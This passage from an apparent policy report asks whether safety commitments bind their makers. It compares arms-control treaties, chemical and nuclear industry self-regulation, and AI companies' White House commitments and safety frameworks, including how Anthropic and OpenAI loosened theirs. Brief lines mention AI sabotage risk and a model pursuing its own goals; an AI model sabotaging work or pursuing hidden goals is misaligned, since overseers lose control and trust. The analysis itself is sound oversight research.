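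New START weakened well before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump never formally replied, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. He wanted a better deal that included China, which refuses to negotiate because it has about 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each.

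It is not clear what, if anything, the two countries agreed afterwards. Russia declared that neither side was still bound but said it intended to keep within the old limits, according to Mail.ru's *Гатилов* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue on limits and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals.

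In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 principle that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out that they set no timeline and did not commit to cutting their arsenals. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* quotes Trump as saying, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

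The end of New START's limits offers a test of whether they restrained the United States and Russia. Experts told Reuters that each country could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. Such a buildup would be good evidence that the treaty was binding. If there is no buildup, the reason may be that neither country wanted more warheads, or that their weapons programmes are in trouble. Kristensen and Korda report that America's new land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget, and that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. Both countries could still load stored warheads onto their existing missiles.

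Outsiders will find it harder to tell how many warheads Russia and the United States have deployed, because the two governments have stopped exchanging official figures under New START. The remaining estimates are easy to misread. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports that Russia's deployed warheads grew for four straight years, to 1,796 in January 2026. But Kristensen and Korda attribute much of the latest increase to a reassessment of what Russia already had. A figure above the treaty's limit of 1,550 also doesn't prove that Russia cheated, because New START counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could carry.

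### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention treats all its members alike. It forbids them to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and it gave those that had any nine months to destroy them or convert them to peaceful use. The United States had already destroyed nearly all of its stock by the time the treaty took effect in 1975, because President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969.

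The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian work on drugs and vaccines. Behind that cover, and in separate military laboratories, tens of thousands of people worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, said that a plant he had run at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime emergency.

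The treaty had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government was suspicious but could not send anyone to investigate, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that worked out where the victims had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind from the plant, and livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

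Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who left it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme much larger than Western intelligence agencies had believed. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and ordered it to stop. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits, but these broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories. The American government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme.

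So for almost two decades the rule failed to restrain the member that had the most to give up. The lack of inspections made cheating safe and left Soviet scientists unable to see that the Americans had stopped. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans had a hidden programme until he toured their former sites in 1991. A country willing to give up its weapons if its rival did the same could not find out whether the rival had.

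Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat because vaccine factories and weapons factories use much of the same equipment. It also argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research.

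### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, relied much less on trust. Each member had to declare what chemical weapons it had and where it kept them. Inspectors from a new body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checked the declarations and watched the weapons being destroyed. Every original member had to destroy its most dangerous weapons on the same schedule, with 1 per cent gone within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten. A country in difficulty could get up to five more years, to April 2012.

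Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had almost 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Both missed the final deadline for destroying them. Russia finished in September 2017, more than five years late, and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years late.

The delays came more from lack of money and local opposition than from a wish to keep the weapons. Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and other countries, including the United States, paid for part of the work. In the United States, people who lived near the storage sites objected to incinerators, and Congress banned moving the weapons across state lines, so the army had to build a plant at each site and develop alternatives to incineration for two of them. Inspectors were present, so treaty members could see that the work was continuing. When it became clear that the 2012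 deadline would be missed, members asked for plans and regular progress reports instead of imposing a penalty. Chayes and Chayes would have seen this as a lack of means to comply, which punishment would not have solved.

The two largest owners had already decided to destroy most of their chemical weapons before the treaty took effect. Congress ordered the American army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons in 1985, twelve years before the treaty took effect, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The American government also wanted to keep 2 per cent of its original stock until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined a ban, but it dropped that demand in 1991 to help the negotiations. For these two countries, the treaty therefore probably added inspections and the destruction of the last few thousand tonnes,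 which were a small part of the 72,304 tonnes but the part that both governments had wanted to keep.

Syria is a harder case because its government wanted its chemical weapons and used them. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries shipped out and destroyed.

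But Syria's declaration was incomplete. Syrian forces dropped chlorine on several towns, and in April 2017 they killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun. Later that year Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that had blamed Syria. Members of the convention responded in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW identify who had carried out an attack. No country has a veto in the OPCW, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights. Assad still kept part of his programme until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government then let inspectors visit sites he had never declared.

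In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock, someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The weapon was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. A woman later died after contact with a discarded bottle of it. The OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical, and Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Western governments also accuse Russia of using chemical agents against Ukrainian troops. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but no government used that power against Syria or Russia. Routine inspectors had verified the destruction of what Russia declared, but a few grams of nerve agent in a laboratory would have been very hard for them to find.

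### Equal rules, inspections or unwanted weapons

| Treaty | What it required of owners | Inspection of their weapons | What the main owners did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Negotiate in good faith | None | Cut their arsenals mostly through other agreements, and are now modernising them |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Destroy everything within nine months | None | The United States had already stopped; the Soviet Union expanded its programme |
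| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declare everything and destroy it within ten to fifteen years | Yes | The United States and Russia destroyed their declared stocks late; Syria hid some and used it |

Applying the same rule to every state may persuade those that own a weapon to sign a treaty, but it doesn't make them comply. Equal treatment is one explanation for the better chemical record, and India's behaviour supports it. India has always refused to join the NPT, which it considers discriminatory, but it joined the chemical convention, admitted to a secret stock of about 1,000 tonnes and had destroyed it by 2009. The biological convention also applied the same rule to every state, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start.

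Inspection explains more of the results. The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban possession in similar terms, but one of the main differences is that only the chemical convention has inspectors, and it has been better obeyed. New START also supports this explanation, because it was unusually well verified and changed the nuclear forces of a state that still valued them highly. Inspectors can't find everything, as Syria showed, but a programme with tens of thousands of workers would have been much harder to hide than a few undeclared stores.

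Sceptics reply, with good reason, that states gave up the weapons they didn't need. Gas drifts with the wind, and troops with masks and suits can fight through it. The United States and Russia also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while their old chemical shells were leaking and expensive to guard. On this view, the chemical convention was an organised way to dispose of unwanted weapons. Its intrusive inspections don't contradict this, because governments accept inspectors more readily when they have little to protect.

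This reply is hard to dismiss because it also explains why, under the same treaty, states that valued a weapon broke the rule and others did not. The Nixon administration thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and gave them up, while Soviet leaders thought they were useful and built more. American generals had little use for sarin, but Assad was fighting rebels in towns that his army struggled to retake, and he kept some.

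Military value doesn't explain everything, though. The two largest owners of chemical weapons had wanted to keep several thousand tonnes, and they gave those up too. Assad had just used chemical weapons, but he handed over 1,300 tonnes of them because he feared American air strikes more than he valued most of his stock. This fits the view that only outside power restrains states. Inspectors then made sure that what he had declared was destroyed. A ban can also make chemical weapons less useful in war, apart from any stigma like the nuclear taboo, because armies can't openly buy, store or train with them.

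The three treaties show that owners sometimes give up a whole class of weapons, that a ban that applies equally to everyone can fail completely, and that inspections can be beaten. Three cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in outcomes came from inspections and how much from the type of weapon, since the two changed together. The politics also differed, because the nuclear and biological treaties date from the rivalry between two superpowers and the chemical one from a period of American dominance (European Leadership Network, 2024). If the Soviet Union had agreed to chemical inspections in 1972, it might have cheated on those too.

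The most useful case would be a ban that applies equally to all members, with inspections, on a weapon that its owners still badly want, but no such case exists. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021 and bans nuclear weapons for all its members, comes closest, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The owner of a leading AI model uses it every day and expects the next one to be worth more, unlike a state holding leaking chemical shells. The Soviet biological programme is a closer comparison, because the same staff and equipment can do dangerous work or ordinary research, and an outsider may need to be inside the building to tell which is going on.

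## Do firms keep the rules they write for themselves?

American chemical companies and nuclear power companies each wrote safety rules for themselves after a disaster. Both feared that the public would blame the whole industry for one company's accident. The nuclear companies sent inspectors into one another's plants, while the chemical companies mostly checked their own compliance for about fifteen years. Many chemical companies never joined their industry's programme, so researchers could compare members' pollution with non-members'.

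### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. People who lived far from a plant did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

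Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. They specified what a company had to organise but left the results up to the company. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but gave no figure. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

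Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway. They thought chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, staff would come to see pollution control as part of their job, and companies would learn from one another at the association's many meetings. Their reasoning is close to the view that AI frameworks bind through reputation and routine, and King and Lenox tested whether it held for pollution.

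They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database in which American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to members in any given year. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

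Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. In one type of analysis, they then improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which compared each company with itself over time, membership made no significant difference, but that result depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had done harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

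The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member's falling emissions did not by themselves show that Responsible Care was working. Members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted campaigners' and regulators' attention to companies outside it.

Any such comparison is difficult because the companies chose whether to join. The programme could look worse than it was if companies joined to get help with pollution they found hard to cut, or better if they were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this selection effect, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies.

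Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for factors that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. An earlier draft of their paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, because it has to do some of the work anyway. That pressure has no direct effect on a Dow plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less when pressure elsewhere has encouraged their owners to join, the programme is probably the reason. The method assumes that Dow does not simply copy its New Jersey improvements to Louisiana. They checked this assumption with statistical tests, though such tests can't prove it.

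The result was worse for the programme than King and Lenox's. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants whose owners had not joined. The average plant in the sample cut its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals about four years of reductions.

A promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution if membership works like insurance, an explanation King and Lenox had offered. A company with a dirty plant can point to its membership when campaigners or a court ask whether it was careless, so it has less reason to spend money on the plant. Sceptics of AI frameworks worry about this kind of legitimation, and here the harm is measurable. The explanation also goes further than the usual sceptical claim that such rules change nothing.

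Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on how the analysis handles companies' choice to join. That would make sense if companies follow a shared rule more readily when ignoring it harms them. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

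### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) included a defence of the programme on the grounds that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

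Later evidence on pollution does not support King's view that his research with Lenox helped this industry programme "achieve its promise" (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification became compulsory. Using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, it found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

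One likely reason is that the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. As Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explained in an earlier draft, a company had to show auditors that it had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress. A plant with a well-run system could therefore pass even if its emissions were high.

Another possible reason is that certification may have had little left to add, because government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Auditing management systems is sometimes useful. The same draft cites two relatively careful studies of a similar certificate, ISO 14001, which found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than others did. But the chemical industry's experience is a warning for AI companies that hire auditors, as the signatories of the 2026 White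 House Accord have promised to do. An auditor can confirm that a company has a risk committee and a testing procedure without confirming that its models are safe.

### Nuclear operators who inspected one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspections worked quite differently from Responsible Care's annual self-assessment:

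1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts from other power companies visits each plant and examines how people run it.
2. The chief executive of the company that owns the plant receives the findings in person.
3. INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5 and honours the best performers at a yearly conference of chief executives.
4. The industry's collective insurer takes the rating into account when it sets the cost of cover.
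5. If a company does not respond, INPO can press it to shut the plant or delay its opening, and can take its concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator.

The first four steps give a company reasons to care about a bad report. The NRC can go further and order a plant to close. In the inequality c ≤ pF + R, the inspections raise p, the chance that someone notices a breach, and the NRC makes F very large.

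Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents INPO as a success for self-regulation. According to King and Lenox, Rees thought it helped that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. He also thought it helped that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", able to audit the programme and punish anyone who exploited it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

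The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what INPO could and could not do by itself. *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the campaign group TMI-Alert, relies largely on press reports but gives a detailed sequence of events. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the plant. A year later it listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then wrote to the chairman of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that standards were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

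The company did not change enough. The NRC had fined it several times, but in its June 1986 annual report the NRC still described the operators as well qualified and said they had a positive attitude to safety. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and having paper-ball fights.

Even then, the company first responded with a reorganisation plan that left most of the same managers in charge. In January 1988 Pate wrote that the plan would not produce the culture change the company needed. The company's president resigned within a month, and its chairman and chief executive retired in April. TMI-Alert attributes both departures to INPO's criticism, though by then the closure was also costing the company about $5 million a month for replacement electricity. That cost mattered much more than any fine. When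 the NRC proposed a $1.25 million penalty in August 1988, the closure had already cost the company more than $90 million.

INPO's inspectors spotted the decline at Peach Bottom more than two years before the NRC acted, but their warnings did not fix it. The case therefore suggests that peer inspection makes a regulator more effective, but it is poor evidence that peer pressure alone can bind a company. Once the plant had closed, Philadelphia Electric had to satisfy people who understood reactors before it could reopen, and they were harder to fool with a cosmetic plan.

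INPO's leaders describe its wider record as a transformation. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports the figures they gave the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 per cent of the power it could have produced in a year, and by 2010 it produced 91 per cent. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

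These are the industry's own figures, and nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC regulated the same plants throughout, and power companies also had a commercial reason to avoid unplanned shutdowns, since a stopped reactor earns nothing. Most importantly, INPO reviewed every American reactor, so there were no non-members for comparison. The studies of Responsible Care are stronger research, and they found that membership either did not reduce pollution or increased it. INPO's success is plausible but has never been tested in the same way.

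With that caveat, the main differences between the programmes are fairly clear. A single accident could disgrace either industry, but INPO also had inspectors from outside the company who watched how people did the work, and it reported to the one person who could change things. It was backed by an insurer that could raise premiums and a regulator that could close the plant. Responsible Care had none of this before 2005, when certification added outside auditors but none of the other features. American competition law had also made it risky for chemical companies to punish one another, which is one reason a government regulator is so useful to a scheme like INPO's.

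AI companies also face stronger competition than nuclear power companies did in the 1980s. A power company that closed a reactor for repairs lost money but usually kept its customers, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. An AI equivalent of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would therefore need stronger penalties than INPO had to achieve the same restraint.

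### What AI companies promised the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers look for dangerous behaviour in their models (red-teaming), protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who find flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do. The White House created no system to check whether the companies kept these promises.

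Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned 30 phrases from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

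The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of them scoring zero. Only Anthropic had disclosed an insider-threat programme.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might also keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories mostly did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The 17 per cent therefore measures how little outsiders knew about the security of model weights, which matters because they cannot reward careful companies without being able to tell them from careless ones.

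The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made neither received full marks. The eight that made at least one averaged 84 per cent. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum where they could share information, because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Only seven got credit for sharing information about risks, because Wang and colleagues did not assume that consortium members did so there.

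Every company also got the point for reporting what its models could do. Companies that want to sell a model already have a reason to advertise its abilities, so this promise probably didn't constrain any of them. The promise to report a model's limitations is a better test because companies have a commercial reason to leave them out. OpenAI, the top scorer, did not get that point.

The wording made it hard to tell what would count as keeping the promises. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The original text also covered only models more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023, so a signatory that never built one could have ignored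 most of the commitments without breaking them.

The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. The two groups had signed only two months apart, and both had more than 15 months to act before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. Von Stein found the same selection effect among the governments that signed the IMF's Article VIII.

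### How much the frameworks promise

The companies' own safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments, but the twelve that Stelling and colleagues scored still did poorly, ranging from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The novelty of the technology therefore can't fully explain the low scores, since in many areas at least one competitor had already written something better.

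The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The industry's best practices would have earned 75 per cent there, but the median company scored 20. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most had no senior executive clearly responsible for risk, as a bank normally would. No company reached 25 per cent for setting the maximum risk it would accept, mostly because the companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. An inspector of an AI company would therefore often have nothing as definite to check as the drawings in one control room at Peach Bottom, where INPO's inspectors reported that 22 of the 23 they reviewed were out of date.

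Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification, a pattern that Zhu later counted in detail. Several frameworks measured a model's risk relative to what competitors had already released. If every company did this, each could lower its standards a little because the others had, without breaking its own rules.

Even a high score would not show that a company keeps its promises. Responsible Care would probably have scored well on paper because it had more than 100 management practices and chief executives' signatures.

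### What would show that a promise changed something

None of these scores can show that a promise caused a company to act. Wang and colleagues assessed the companies only once, after they had signed, and did not compare them with companies that had not. A company that scored 80 per cent might have scored the same without signing the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues did not set out to measure conduct.

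Without a comparison to companies that made no promise, a before-and-after figure can overstate a promise's effect. Suppose companies that promised to use outside testers gave them an average of 10 days with each new model before the promise and 25 days afterwards, an increase of 15 days. Suppose also that companies that promised nothing went from 8 days to 20 over the same period, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for testing. Since those companies added 12 days without a promise, the promise can explain at most about 3 of the 15 days. Vidovic and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the chemical plants.

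It would be difficult to do the same for AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. Nearly all the leading American developers signed the White House commitments within a few months. The developers that did not sign were mostly smaller or in other countries, and may have faced different pressures.

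Researchers could instead compare practices within a company. The White House commitments covered labelling AI-generated sound and images but not text. If signatories made much more progress on sound and images than on text after July 2023, but not before, the commitments might be part of the reason. The comparison would still be imperfect because text is harder to label reliably.

Researchers can also test whether commitments matter by looking at ones that companies have dropped. If a company drops a commitment and soon stops the practice, the commitment was probably why the practice lasted, unless the company dropped it because it had already decided to stop. If the practice continues, the commitment may never have mattered, or the practice may have become a habit that no longer needs a rule. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by looking at how much the practice costs,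 since a company is less likely to continue an expensive practice out of habit.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments ask companies to report, six months after making a promise, what they did only because of it. Such reports would be useful, but each company would still be grading itself, as under Responsible Care. The most convincing evidence would come from internal documents, such as a release schedule from before the promise and security budgets from before and after it. Somebody independent would need permission to read these documents and publish what they found. INPO's inspectors were allowed to read companies' internal documents but usually not to publish their findings. In September 1988, after trying for months to get information about Peach Bottom from Philadelphia Electric, the governor of Pennsylvania ordered the company and INPO to release their files, and the company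 appealed.

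## What did AI companies do when a safety commitment became costly?

A safety commitment doesn't restrict a company until one of its models comes close to the condition that triggers it. Anthropic and OpenAI began to reach that point in 2025, and over the next year and a half each had to choose several times whether to keep a commitment, rewrite it, or hold back something it wanted to release. Outsiders can't read the internal plans that would explain these choices, but they can usually see the order of events. If a company loosens a rule just before it would apply, the rule has hardly bound the company.

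### Anthropic's first misses

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It first had trouble with much smaller commitments. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished a round of tests for dangerous capabilities three days after the policy's three-month deadline. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, and the tests in one field could not establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that none of this had put its models' safety at much risk.

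In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that short deadlines led to rushed tests and that the three extra days had produced better ones. This is believable, and the company deserves some credit for reporting that it missed the deadline. But meeting the deadline would have required little sacrifice, and Anthropic still missed it and then relaxed it.

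### The security standard of May 2025

Anthropic faced a more demanding commitment in May 2025, when it prepared to release Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards. These consisted of measures against misuse by customers and a security standard meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights.

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic amended a footnote to that standard. The standard already exempted Anthropic from defending against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The amendment extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that it could stop, say, a skilled engineer who decided to copy the weights and sell them.

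Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's two reasons. The first is that the danger from chemical and biological weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them one. The second is that few employees could steal a model. The first reason is incomplete, because a thief who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The second is better, but the company would still need to guard against those few employees.

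It's hard to say what Anthropic would have given up by keeping the old standard, because its staff disagreed about what the standard meant. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some thought the company was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. If that reading was correct, Anthropic would have had to delay Claude Opus 4 or release it in breach of the policy, and it avoided both by changing the text. Others had always assumed a lower standard, which Karnofsky thinks the company probably met with room to spare. On their reading, the amendment only made the intended meaning explicit. Anthropic called the revision minor, which would have been easier to believe if it had made the change six months earlier.

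### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI had added its escape clause in April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. As in the example of Larch and Heron, the clause lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had not yet classed any model as High, so the clause weakened a commitment about future models without removing any existing protection.

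Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier. Williams and Freund describe how it widened an exception in its safety policy. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that more advanced AI could help prevent. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

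OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, which demands little if the rival has almost none. Anthropic's clause set no such minimum but required the company to campaign for a law. Under both clauses, the company itself judges a competitor's safeguards, even though it can't inspect them and wants to beat that competitor.

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause, and it would have to say so publicly if it did. But an unused clause can still weaken a framework, because engineers who know a requirement may disappear have less reason to treat it as fixed.

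### The end of the promise to pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy removed the company's promise to pause. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Kept the promise but widened the exception to cover careless rivals; tested models less often |
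| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added new thresholds; dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; added public goals and regular reports on risk |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and that Anthropic remained free to pause |
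| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research; required Anthropic to disclose redactions |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, particularly in version 3.2. The change in version 2.1 looks technical but affected the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes an old exchange in which a critic said the policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the company had promised to set the conditions for halting after ASL-3 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic dropped what seems to be the same promise two months before reaching ASL-3.

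Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. One of its thresholds was the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0.

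Crossing this threshold would have required fairly little of Anthropic, even though the change looks like a company moving a line as its model reached it. Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The next thresholds would have been harder to meet, and Karnofsky says the company's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. People understood the old policy to require Anthropic, at that point, to either protect against state-backed hackers or pause.

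Version 3.0 moved that level of protection into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy. It kept the ASL-3 safeguards, the officer responsible for the policy, a channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside check on whether the company had followed its procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets nonbinding public goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

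Three conditional promises took the place of the old one:

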